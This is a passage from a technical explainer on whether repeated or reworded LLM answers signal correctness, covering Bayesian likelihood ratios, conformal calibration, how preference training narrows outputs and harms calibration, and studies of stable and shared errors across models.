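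Now suppose that further training makes the model more stable across the board, at 99% for right readings and 90% for wrong ones, without changing which readings it prefers. (Preference training can have this kind of effect.) The ratio drops to 1.1, and a stable answer raises the chance only to about 72%. Counting cases per 100 instructions shows what happened:

| | Right and stable | Wrong and stable | Right and unstable | Wrong and unstable |
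|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 66.5 | 18 | 3.5 | 12 |
| After the training | 69.3 | 27 | 0.7 | 3 |

The model is wrong 30 times in 100 both before and after the training. Before the training, it gave conflicting answers in 12 of those 30 cases, which could warn a user of the error. Afterwards, it does so in only 3. A user who judged the model by its consistency would think it had improved.

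An unstable reading is probably wrong both before and after the training. Its chance of being right falls from about 23% to about 19%, so instability becomes a slightly more reliable warning. It also becomes much rarer, appearing for about 4 instructions in 100 instead of about 16.

These figures are invented, but the same rule applies to real ones. In the multiple-choice test described earlier, Llama 3.3 70B was stable on about 98% of the questions it usually got right and 80% of those it usually got wrong. The likelihood ratio, which required an answer key to calculate, was therefore roughly 1.2, so a stable answer raised the chance of being right only from 80% to 83%.

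### Why a second batch adds so little

Repeating a test on the same model does not justify applying the same likelihood ratio each time. If a tester ran ten batches with the first model, found the same stable reading in each, and multiplied the odds by 1.6 every time, their confidence would rise from 70% to more than 99%.

The mistake is to treat each batch as fresh evidence. For a fixed model and prompt, each reading has some fixed probability. Call the probability of the favorite $q$. Every run is a random draw that depends on $q$ and on nothing else about the case, so once $q$ is known,

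$$P(\text{next runs}\mid q,\ \text{reading right}) = P(\text{next runs}\mid q,\ \text{reading wrong})$$

Once the tester knows $q$, the likelihood ratio of any further run is exactly 1. Early runs provide some evidence because the tester doesn't yet know $q$, and a high $q$ is somewhat more common when the model is right. Later runs only make the estimate of $q$ more precise. On the mailing list, the tester's estimate of 98% is typically off by about two percentage points after 50 runs, and would be off by about 0.2 points after 5,000.

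The owner's intention has no effect on these draws. If she had meant people who had stopped buying but had typed the same words, the assistant would have produced its 49 and 1 with the same probabilities. Even 5,000 runs therefore can't settle which meaning she intended, but asking her would.

### Calibration on cases with known answers

Asking the owner about every instruction is impractical, but she can say what she meant by a sample of them. Mouzouni's certification method uses this sample for conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a list of candidate answers for each new case and guarantees how often the list contains a right one.

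Suppose the owner has labelled 99 past instructions with what she meant, and wants a list that contains her meaning at least 90% of the time.

1. The tester runs each of the 99 instructions ten times and ranks the assistant's readings from most to least frequent.
2. For each instruction, the tester notes the rank of the reading she meant. If it never came up, its rank counts as infinite. Say it came first for 82 instructions, second for 11 and never came up for 6.
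3. The tester sorts the 99 ranks from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of labelled cases and $\alpha$ is the accepted failure rate. Here that is position 90, where the rank is 2.
4. For each new instruction, the assistant shows her its two most frequent readings.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new instruction comes from the same pool as the old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This doesn't depend on how good the model is or how its errors arise, so the guarantee holds even for a model with many stable errors.

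Mouzouni adds that the list's coverage will exceed its target by at most $1/(n+1)$, which would be one percentage point here. This limit requires all the ranks to differ, but in practice most tie. In the example, the top two readings covered 93 of the 99 cases, well above the 90% target.

However, a list can only contain readings the model has produced. If her meaning had never come up for ten or more of the 99 instructions, position 90 would hold an infinite rank, and no finite list would meet the target. Stable errors cause this problem because when the wrong reading has a 98% chance per run, 82% of ten-run batches contain only that reading.

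The same thing happened in Mouzouni's main tests of GPT-4.1. The lists met the 90% target on grade-school math and on a test of common misconceptions, but reached only 83.8% on general knowledge, 79.2% on movie recommendations and 70.7% on programming. Mouzouni attributes the shortfalls to questions the model never got right in twenty attempts. His software returned finite lists anyway, so the guarantee did not apply on those three tests.

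Mouzouni also proposes a single score called the reliability level, which is the number of labelled cases where the top reading was right, divided by $n+1$. It would be 82% for the owner's assistant, and it was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on grade-school math. The score is a useful estimate, but the guarantee covers only a target chosen in advance, and here the target comes from the same data. Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 labelled cases are enough. With 50 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically moves the score by about six points.

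Trying several prompts and keeping the one with the best score makes the problem worse. Li and Long tested ordinary error bars that should fail 5% of the time. When they picked the best of several set-ups on the same labelled cases, the error bars failed in up to 22.5% of trials. Their own certificate, whose margin widens with the number of set-ups tried, never failed in those trials, but it is cautious. On grade-school math, its upper bound on the error rate was 10.9% for a set-up whose error rate on fresh questions was 3.9%.

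The 90% is also an average over instructions, so the assistant could meet the target even if it missed the right reading for half of the unclear requests, as long as it listed the right reading for nearly all routine ones.

The labelled cases also have to resemble the new ones. Statisticians call the exact condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probabilities. It fails if the tester picked especially hard instructions to label, or if the provider updates the model afterwards. It would also fail if the owner hired a marketing manager who used "inactive" differently, and the tester would then need new labels from the manager.

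## Training studies: how preference learning narrows a model's answers

The Bayes example assumed that further training could make a model more stable without changing which readings it is most likely to give. Preference training can have this effect, partly because raters slightly prefer the more familiar-sounding of two equally good answers. Training can turn that slight preference into a large difference in the answers' probabilities.

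### From ratings to probabilities

In the standard form of preference training, developers use people's rankings of answers to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how much it predicts raters would like them. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The training looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

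$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities under $\pi$ are from those under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$.

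The best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity being maximized equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best solution. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model.

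### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human ratings contain a typicality bias, a preference for conventional text. They draw on psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability a base model gives it. A base model has only been through pretraining, so its probabilities reflect how people ordinarily write.

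They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer does the task, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the solution above turns the bias term into a power, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha/\beta}$. The noise multiplies every answer to a prompt by the same factor, so it cancels. That leaves

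$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

With no bias, the power $\gamma$ is 1. Any positive bias raises $\gamma$ above 1, which favors answers that were already probable under the base model. A stronger bias or a weaker penalty raises $\gamma$ further.

### Two equally good readings

Suppose that in 60% of runs a base model takes "inactive customers" to mean people who have stopped buying, and in the other 40% it takes the phrase to mean people with closed accounts. Raters who see only the instruction can't tell which the owner meant, so suppose both readings get the same true reward. The reward terms cancel, and the new probability of the first reading is $0.6^\gamma/(0.6^\gamma + 0.4^\gamma)$. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

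| Power $\gamma$ | Stopped buying | Closed account | Chance that ten runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 7% |
| 6 | 92% | 8% | 43% |

The model now favors one reading more strongly, but it has no more information about what the owner meant. If 60% of owners who write these words mean people who have stopped buying, the base model gave that reading about as often as owners meant it. At a power of 6, the model gives that reading 92% of the time, although still only 60% of owners mean it.

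The less typical reading can still become the more likely answer if raters recognize it as better. This happens when its true reward is higher by an amount $\delta$ greater than $(\alpha+\beta)\ln 1.5$. So the bias matters most where raters see little difference in quality.

### Measuring the bias

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, with a standard error of 0.07 for each. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality multiplied an answer's odds of the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

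A second test used five base models and four sets of preference data. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence because the pairs did not have matching correctness ratings and GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one set.

Even the HelpSteer result may partly reflect real differences in quality, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical.

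The estimates of $\alpha$ also can't go directly into the formula for $\gamma$, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the test used the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the whole-answer log-probability. The power $\gamma$ would be about 1.06 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.57 at $\beta = 0.01$. HelpSteer therefore supports the direction of the effect, but not powers as large as 3 or 6 for answers of that length.

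Preference training can narrow answers even without typicality bias. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that this training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference for the majority view. If 55% of raters favor one reading, the usual model of ratings gives that reading a reward advantage of $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, this advantage multiplies the reading's odds by about 7.4, so two readings that started at 50% each end up at 88% and 12%.

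### Where the variety goes

Preference training is one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), an early attempt to separate the effects of these stages, found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of a model's outputs differently. The effects also depended on whether the researchers measured variety in next-token predictions or in finished answers.

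*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of variety in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect on variety as a share of the base model's variety.

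| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | only stage | 93% |

Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost most of the variety in its answers before any preference training. It had learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model but then learned from a broader mix of examples, which restored some variety, and DPO then reduced it again. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but it answered only 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

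Other work places the loss of variety at a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the answers had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that some models give answers that are too varied. Typicality bias is therefore one of several causes of mode collapse, and its contribution probably varies by model.

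### The same answer in different words

A model can use more varied words while its answers become more alike in meaning. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A tester who compared only the wording would conclude that training had made its answers more varied.

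Automatic measures of meaning also miss some losses of variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that story openings and the rise and fall of emotional tone became less varied, even in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity. The usual scores, based on wording or on numerical representations of meaning, are too superficial to measure such patterns.

Similarity scores can also make conflicting answers look alike. On questions about contested values, Think's answers became much closer on the meaning score, but a program that checks pairs of answers for logical conflict still found more contradiction than agreement. Similarity scores alone therefore can't establish whether fifty replies rest on the same interpretation. In the mailing list example, a tester would have to check which customers each run removed.

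### Confidence before and after training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by agreement between runs. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the largest group's share. Among questions with 70% agreement, a calibrated model's most common answer is right 70% of the time.

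In more than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and math, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even small ones, so the stability of their answers was good evidence of correctness. Many models that had been through post-training were overconfident, so their answers were less accurate at the same level of agreement. Of three versions of one Mistral model, the version with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

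Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by what each kind of training penalizes. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If its runs agreed 70% of the time on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would reduce the penalty. Pretraining therefore tends to remove such gaps between agreement and accuracy when the model can easily learn to correct them. Preference training lacks this pressure because it favors answers with high rewards.

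Agreement between runs can also be too low to reflect a model's accuracy. When base models reasoned step by step through grade-school math, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many runs gave a different one.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models on multiple-choice knowledge questions before and after post-training. It took each model's confidence directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. The calibration error below, shown for three of the models, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points.

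| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |

Across all six, accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%, while the calibration error rose from about 6 to 22 points. The chat format caused almost 3 points of that increase and the training caused the rest. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

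Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. The same models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it, with the gap depending on how the researchers asked. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to another cause of overconfidence. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

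### When the favorite is right

Developers narrow a model's answers on purpose, and this often benefits the user. On grade-school math, the Olmo 3 base model was right in 56% of attempts, but when given 16 attempts per problem, it found a right answer to at least 94% of the problems. Olmo 3 Think, the post-trained version, was right in 93% of attempts. Post-training mostly made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce.

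Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct answers alone to see how much of the lost variety was just the loss of wrong answers. Less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, compared with 57% to 64% on math and 83% on a test of instructions with checkable format rules. Most of the loss on the format-rules test was therefore variety among acceptable answers.

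Narrowing 16 answers to one by majority vote lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA compared with taking a single answer, because the models converged on the misconception that each question was designed to test.

The mailing-list illustration shows both effects. If 60% of owners mean people who have stopped buying, a base model that splits its runs 60/40 matches the owner's meaning 52% of the time. At a power of 6, the average match rate rises to 58%, but the 40% of owners who mean something else now get the wrong list in 92% of runs.

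### Asking for several answers at once

The suppressed alternatives are often easy to recover. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, it answered "California" 95 times and named only one other state. They then tried verbalized sampling, asking the model for several answers at once with a probability for each. "California" appeared five times in 100 answers, and the model named 20 different states.

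They argue that a collapsed model still returns its most probable response, but when the request is for a range of answers, that response is itself varied. On a creative-writing test, the diversity score of the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu fell from 22.5% before post-training to 5.3% after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised it to about 15%, two thirds of the original score. It did not reduce factual accuracy, which averaged 33% across models on 300 short questions, compared with 31% without it.

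Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. On questions with many valid answers, such as the one about states, separate requests covered 10% of the possible answers on average. Asking for a plain list raised coverage to 64%, and adding probabilities raised it only to 67%.

Other evidence suggests that post-training suppresses alternatives without erasing them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts where every option should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls gave the same option, even though the models could describe the right distribution. For some prompts, the top option was more than a million times as likely as the next, a gap that no available temperature setting could overcome. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in base models' internal activity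 that tracks confidence. Adding that pattern to the post-trained versions still changed their stated confidence.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't restore the lost variety on their own. They tested this by switching off Think's written reasoning, which did not bring the variety back, but they did not try asking for lists. The Tulu result is more encouraging, though a third of the variety was still missing.

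The shop owner could use the same method and ask the assistant for several possible meanings of "inactive customers", with a probability for each. The list might remind her to specify closed accounts. She should be more careful with the probabilities, because they may reflect how common each meaning is in writing, which is only a rough guide to what she meant. In a small test with US states, the stated probabilities roughly matched how often each state appeared as an answer in a large collection of web pages.

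### From stories to instructions

Much of this evidence, including the Tulu result and the work on story openings, comes from creative writing. A request for a poem has many good answers, so it is realistic to assume that they have equal true rewards. An owner who writes "inactive customers" usually means one thing, and the possible readings look equally good only to raters who don't know which one she meant. The mechanism can still affect how a model reads instructions like hers, but the size of the effect in poems doesn't predict its size in instructions. The calibration results don't measure the effect on such instructions either, because they come from questions with answer keys.

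Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday decisions where people reasonably disagree, always favoring the same side, such as individual choice over the group's interests. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question, even if they had leaned the other way before. The trained side corresponds to a model's default reading of an instruction, the one it uses when the instruction leaves the matter open.

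With more supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or DPO, the models also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side. In RLHF and DPO, the effect was stronger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. If the same happened with the mailing list, an assistant might keep removing people who had stopped buying even after the owner explained that she meant closed accounts. The effect is probably weaker in commercial training, which mixes many goals, than in these deliberately one-sided experiments.

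In most of the failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the side it had been told to take. Dierking and colleagues then gave the most heavily trained Llama models a little extra practice at telling the two sides apart. Success at following either side rose from near zero to more than 90%, while the default mostly stayed in place. A model can therefore keep a strong default and still follow a correction. But the owner has to notice the wrong reading first, which is harder when the model picks one reading of an unclear request without saying so.

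## Repeated and reworded questions scored against known answers

To count how often a model repeats a mistake, researchers need questions with known answers, so most of the evidence comes from exams and quizzes. In the tests below, the share of wrong answers that were stable ranged from 5% to 83%, depending on the model, the questions and the definition of stability. Stable answers were still right more often than unstable ones in nearly every test.

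### Fifty answers to each question

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They asked each question 50 times at temperature 1.0. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

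For each question, Ding measured what share of the 50 answers matched the most common one, and checked whether that answer was right. Across twelve comparisons, the rank correlation between that share and correctness, which is 0 when there is no relationship and at most 1, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally higher on AIME than on GPQA, probably because GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers match by chance more easily.

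The table shows the GPQA results. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the answers matched. The last column is calculated from Ding's rounded figures.

| Model | Most common answer right | Questions with high agreement | Wrong when agreement was high | Wrong when agreement was lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
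| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than mini's did on the same questions, but they were no more accurate. GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time. About 71% of its wrong answers had high agreement, compared with 46% of mini's. Post-training could produce this pattern by making a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate, but Ding did not test the cause.

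The course participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with one fixed prompt and recorded versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than mini, 89% versus 82%, and both were right on 48% of the questions.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, mini's most common answer had the same content as before on only 35% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, but the margins of error overlap because there were so few questions.

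A few of the stable errors may be mistakes in the answer key. For example, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D to one question whose key lists B. Such mistakes make stable errors look more common than they are.

### Stable errors in larger models

A stricter definition of a stable error gives lower rates. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected each model's answer to each question at temperature zero and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a stable error only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on trivia and science questions. The table gives the trivia results for six of these models. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

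| Model | Stable errors | Unstable errors | Stable share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The larger models made far fewer mistakes, mostly because they made fewer unstable errors. The number of stable errors rose between the smallest and middle-sized models, then stayed level or fell somewhat. A user of the largest models would therefore see fewer errors in total, but repeating questions would expose a smaller share of them.

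Two examples suggest where stable errors come from. A model kept answering aluminum when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, but the right answer is magnesium. Tan and colleagues found blogs and articles that make the same mistake. The model also kept answering "new moon" when asked which moon appears when the earth is between the moon and the sun. The right answer is a full moon, so the model may have confused two closely related ideas. These are individual cases, and finding the causes of stable errors in general would require access to the training data.

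They also tested a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers. Given one wrong and one right answer, it should rate the wrong one as more likely to be an error, and guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The detector succeeded 82% to 92% of the time on unstable errors but only 36% to 54% on stable ones. A poor result on stable errors is almost inevitable because, by definition, they show no disagreement. Some right answers do, so the detector will often rate the right answer as the likelier error.

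A different detector, trained on the model's internal activity, reached 75% to 86% on stable errors when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. Adding a second model's internal activity raised this to between 81% and 93%. Internal activity therefore contains some information about these errors, but the detector needs labelled examples to learn to find it.

### Agents that repeat their steps

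An agent that makes the same early mistake every time it attempts a task can reach the same bad result each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents that could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) each attempted 200 questions ten times, and each question required facts from more than one document.

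Mehta measured consistency by counting the different sequences of actions an agent took in its ten runs on a question. Two or fewer counted as consistent, and four or more as inconsistent. Answers were right in 82% to 87% of consistent cases, depending on the model, and in 41% to 65% of inconsistent ones.

Consistent answers scored much worse on hard questions. The scoring software marked the answer wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where a model was consistent on a hard question. But Mehta defined a hard question as one on which the four models averaged less than 40% accuracy, so most answers to these questions had to be wrong. About 30% of the 52 were also right answers that the software failed to recognize, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient scoring, consistent cases did 9 to 16 percentage points better than inconsistent ones even on the hard questions.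 The result therefore doesn't show that consistency is a bad sign on hard questions, only that agents can follow the same path to a wrong answer many times.

About 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came from consistent cases, compared with 25% of Llama's. Claude was the most accurate of the four models, so this fits Tan and colleagues' finding that stronger models make fewer errors but a larger share of them are stable.

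A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Mehta attributes the limited gain to early wrong steps that commit an agent to a bad path. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The same rule raised Gemini's accuracy by only about one point.

### Ten ways to change a question

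Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and found that rewording questions usually changed a model's overall accuracy only slightly. Individual answers varied much more, switching between right and wrong on more than 23% of questions in the worst cases, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the overall score. Models often answered a question correctly in at least one wording, which suggests that the models contained the knowledge but did not always use it.

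In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Gondara and Novikova of the investment company Vanguard studied errors that persist when questions are reworded. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four finance datasets. Three contained multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and the fourth required calculations from financial tables.

They changed each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each:

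- rewording the question
- translating it into Spanish, French or German
- reordering the answer options
- relabelling the options, for example from A, B and C to X, Y and Z
- rewording the wrong options
- adding true background information
- adding irrelevant but plausible text
- swapping conditions whose order makes no difference
- varying the instructions on how to reason
- reversing the meaning of the question.

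One model wrote the variants and another checked them. An observation consists of the model's answers to one original question and its three variants of one kind. The researchers scored the agreement among the four answers from 0 to 1 and called a score of at least 0.8 high consistency. This gave 23,170 observations:

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
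| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The answers were stable in 92.5% of the right cases and 60.2% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Keeping only the stable answers would cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. It would also discard about a tenth of the answers and leave 60% of the errors among the answers the user now trusts.

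Zhang, Gondara and Novikova emphasize that in 77.7% of the stable errors, all the variants produced an identical wrong answer. This figure adds less than it seems to, because the scoring method largely determines it. On a multiple-choice question, a single differing answer among the four lowers the score to 0.59:

$$1-\frac{H}{\log 4} = 1-\frac{0.562}{1.386} \approx 0.59$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Every multiple-choice case that reaches 0.8 must therefore have four identical answers. The three multiple-choice datasets supplied 942 of the 1,213 stable errors (77.7%). The other 271 came from the calculation questions, where they made up 83% of all errors, and none of these 271 cases had answers that counted as identical.

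The same arithmetic helps explain why a stricter threshold made so little difference. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the share of observations that were stable errors from 7.2% to 5.05%. On multiple-choice questions, every threshold between 0.6 and 1.0 selects the same cases.

The number of observations also overstates the independent evidence. The researchers drew 200 questions from each dataset, so the 23,170 observations come from about 800 questions, or roughly 29 per question. If a model misunderstands one question, that mistake can appear many times in the table. The percentages may still be about right, but their margins of error are wider than they would be with 23,170 separate questions.

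Unlike the other changes, reversing a question's meaning should change the correct answer. A model that keeps its original answer has missed the reversal. Only 42 of the 1,213 stable errors came from this test. On this test, GPT-5.5 made stable errors in 6.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.2%.

### When different models agree

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 stable errors on the 4,264 cases that both had answered. They calculated that the models would share about 45 if they failed independently, so the observed number was about 3.5 times as high. That calculation treats all questions as equally difficult. Even two otherwise unrelated models will both miss hard questions more often than easy ones, so difficulty probably explains part of the excess.

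Comparing which wrong answer the models choose reduces this problem. On the GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model missed, Ding counted how often they picked the same wrong option. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Chance would have produced matches on 27% to 38% of the questions, after accounting for each model's tendency to favor certain options. With only 12 questions, the Opus result could still be due to chance.

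Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting with five open models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. They took 25 answers per question from each model and also pooled all 125 answers into a single vote. The yes-or-no questions covered expert knowledge, general facts, common sense and future events. None of the voting methods consistently beat a single answer. On one set of factual questions, for example, a majority vote raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% and left another's at 61%. Three of the question sets had only 100 questions each and the expert set had 35, so the tests could have missed modest gains.

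The models also shared mistakes on math problems, where answers don't come from a short list of options. On 53% of the problems that more than one model got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer.

Models can share habits of choosing as well as false beliefs, so false beliefs don't explain all of this agreement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35.

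Other studies suggest that better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, models' errors match more often when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base design. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

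Tan and colleagues reached a more hopeful result when they checked how many of Qwen2.5 7B's stable errors were also stable errors for another model. The share was 5% to 14% on trivia and 13% to 29% on science questions, depending on the other model.

These results are compatible because the studies divide by different totals. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's stable errors, including those on questions that the other model got right or answered inconsistently. The 53% figure covers only questions that several models got wrong. Comparing answers with a second model can therefore expose many of the first model's stable errors, but two models that agree may still share a mistake.

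### Models that approve their own work

Many automated systems ask a model to check what it has just produced. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with their earlier output. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer. The model then answers the new question and counts as consistent if it picks that option.

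This kind of consistency differs from giving the same answer in repeated runs. A model that rejected its own work every time would be stable under resampling but inconsistent on this measure. When the researchers repeated 200 of their tests five times, an average of 92% of each test's outcomes matched its most common outcome.

They compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models reproduced these mistakes more often, even after adjusting for accuracy on a medical exam. A consistency score 0.1 higher, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

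Consistency was linked to safety when comparing different models, but not when comparing topics within a single model. Once the analysis accounted for which model was answering, the estimated effect fell by almost 90% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A hospital therefore could not use a model's consistency scores to find the medical topics where that model is least safe.

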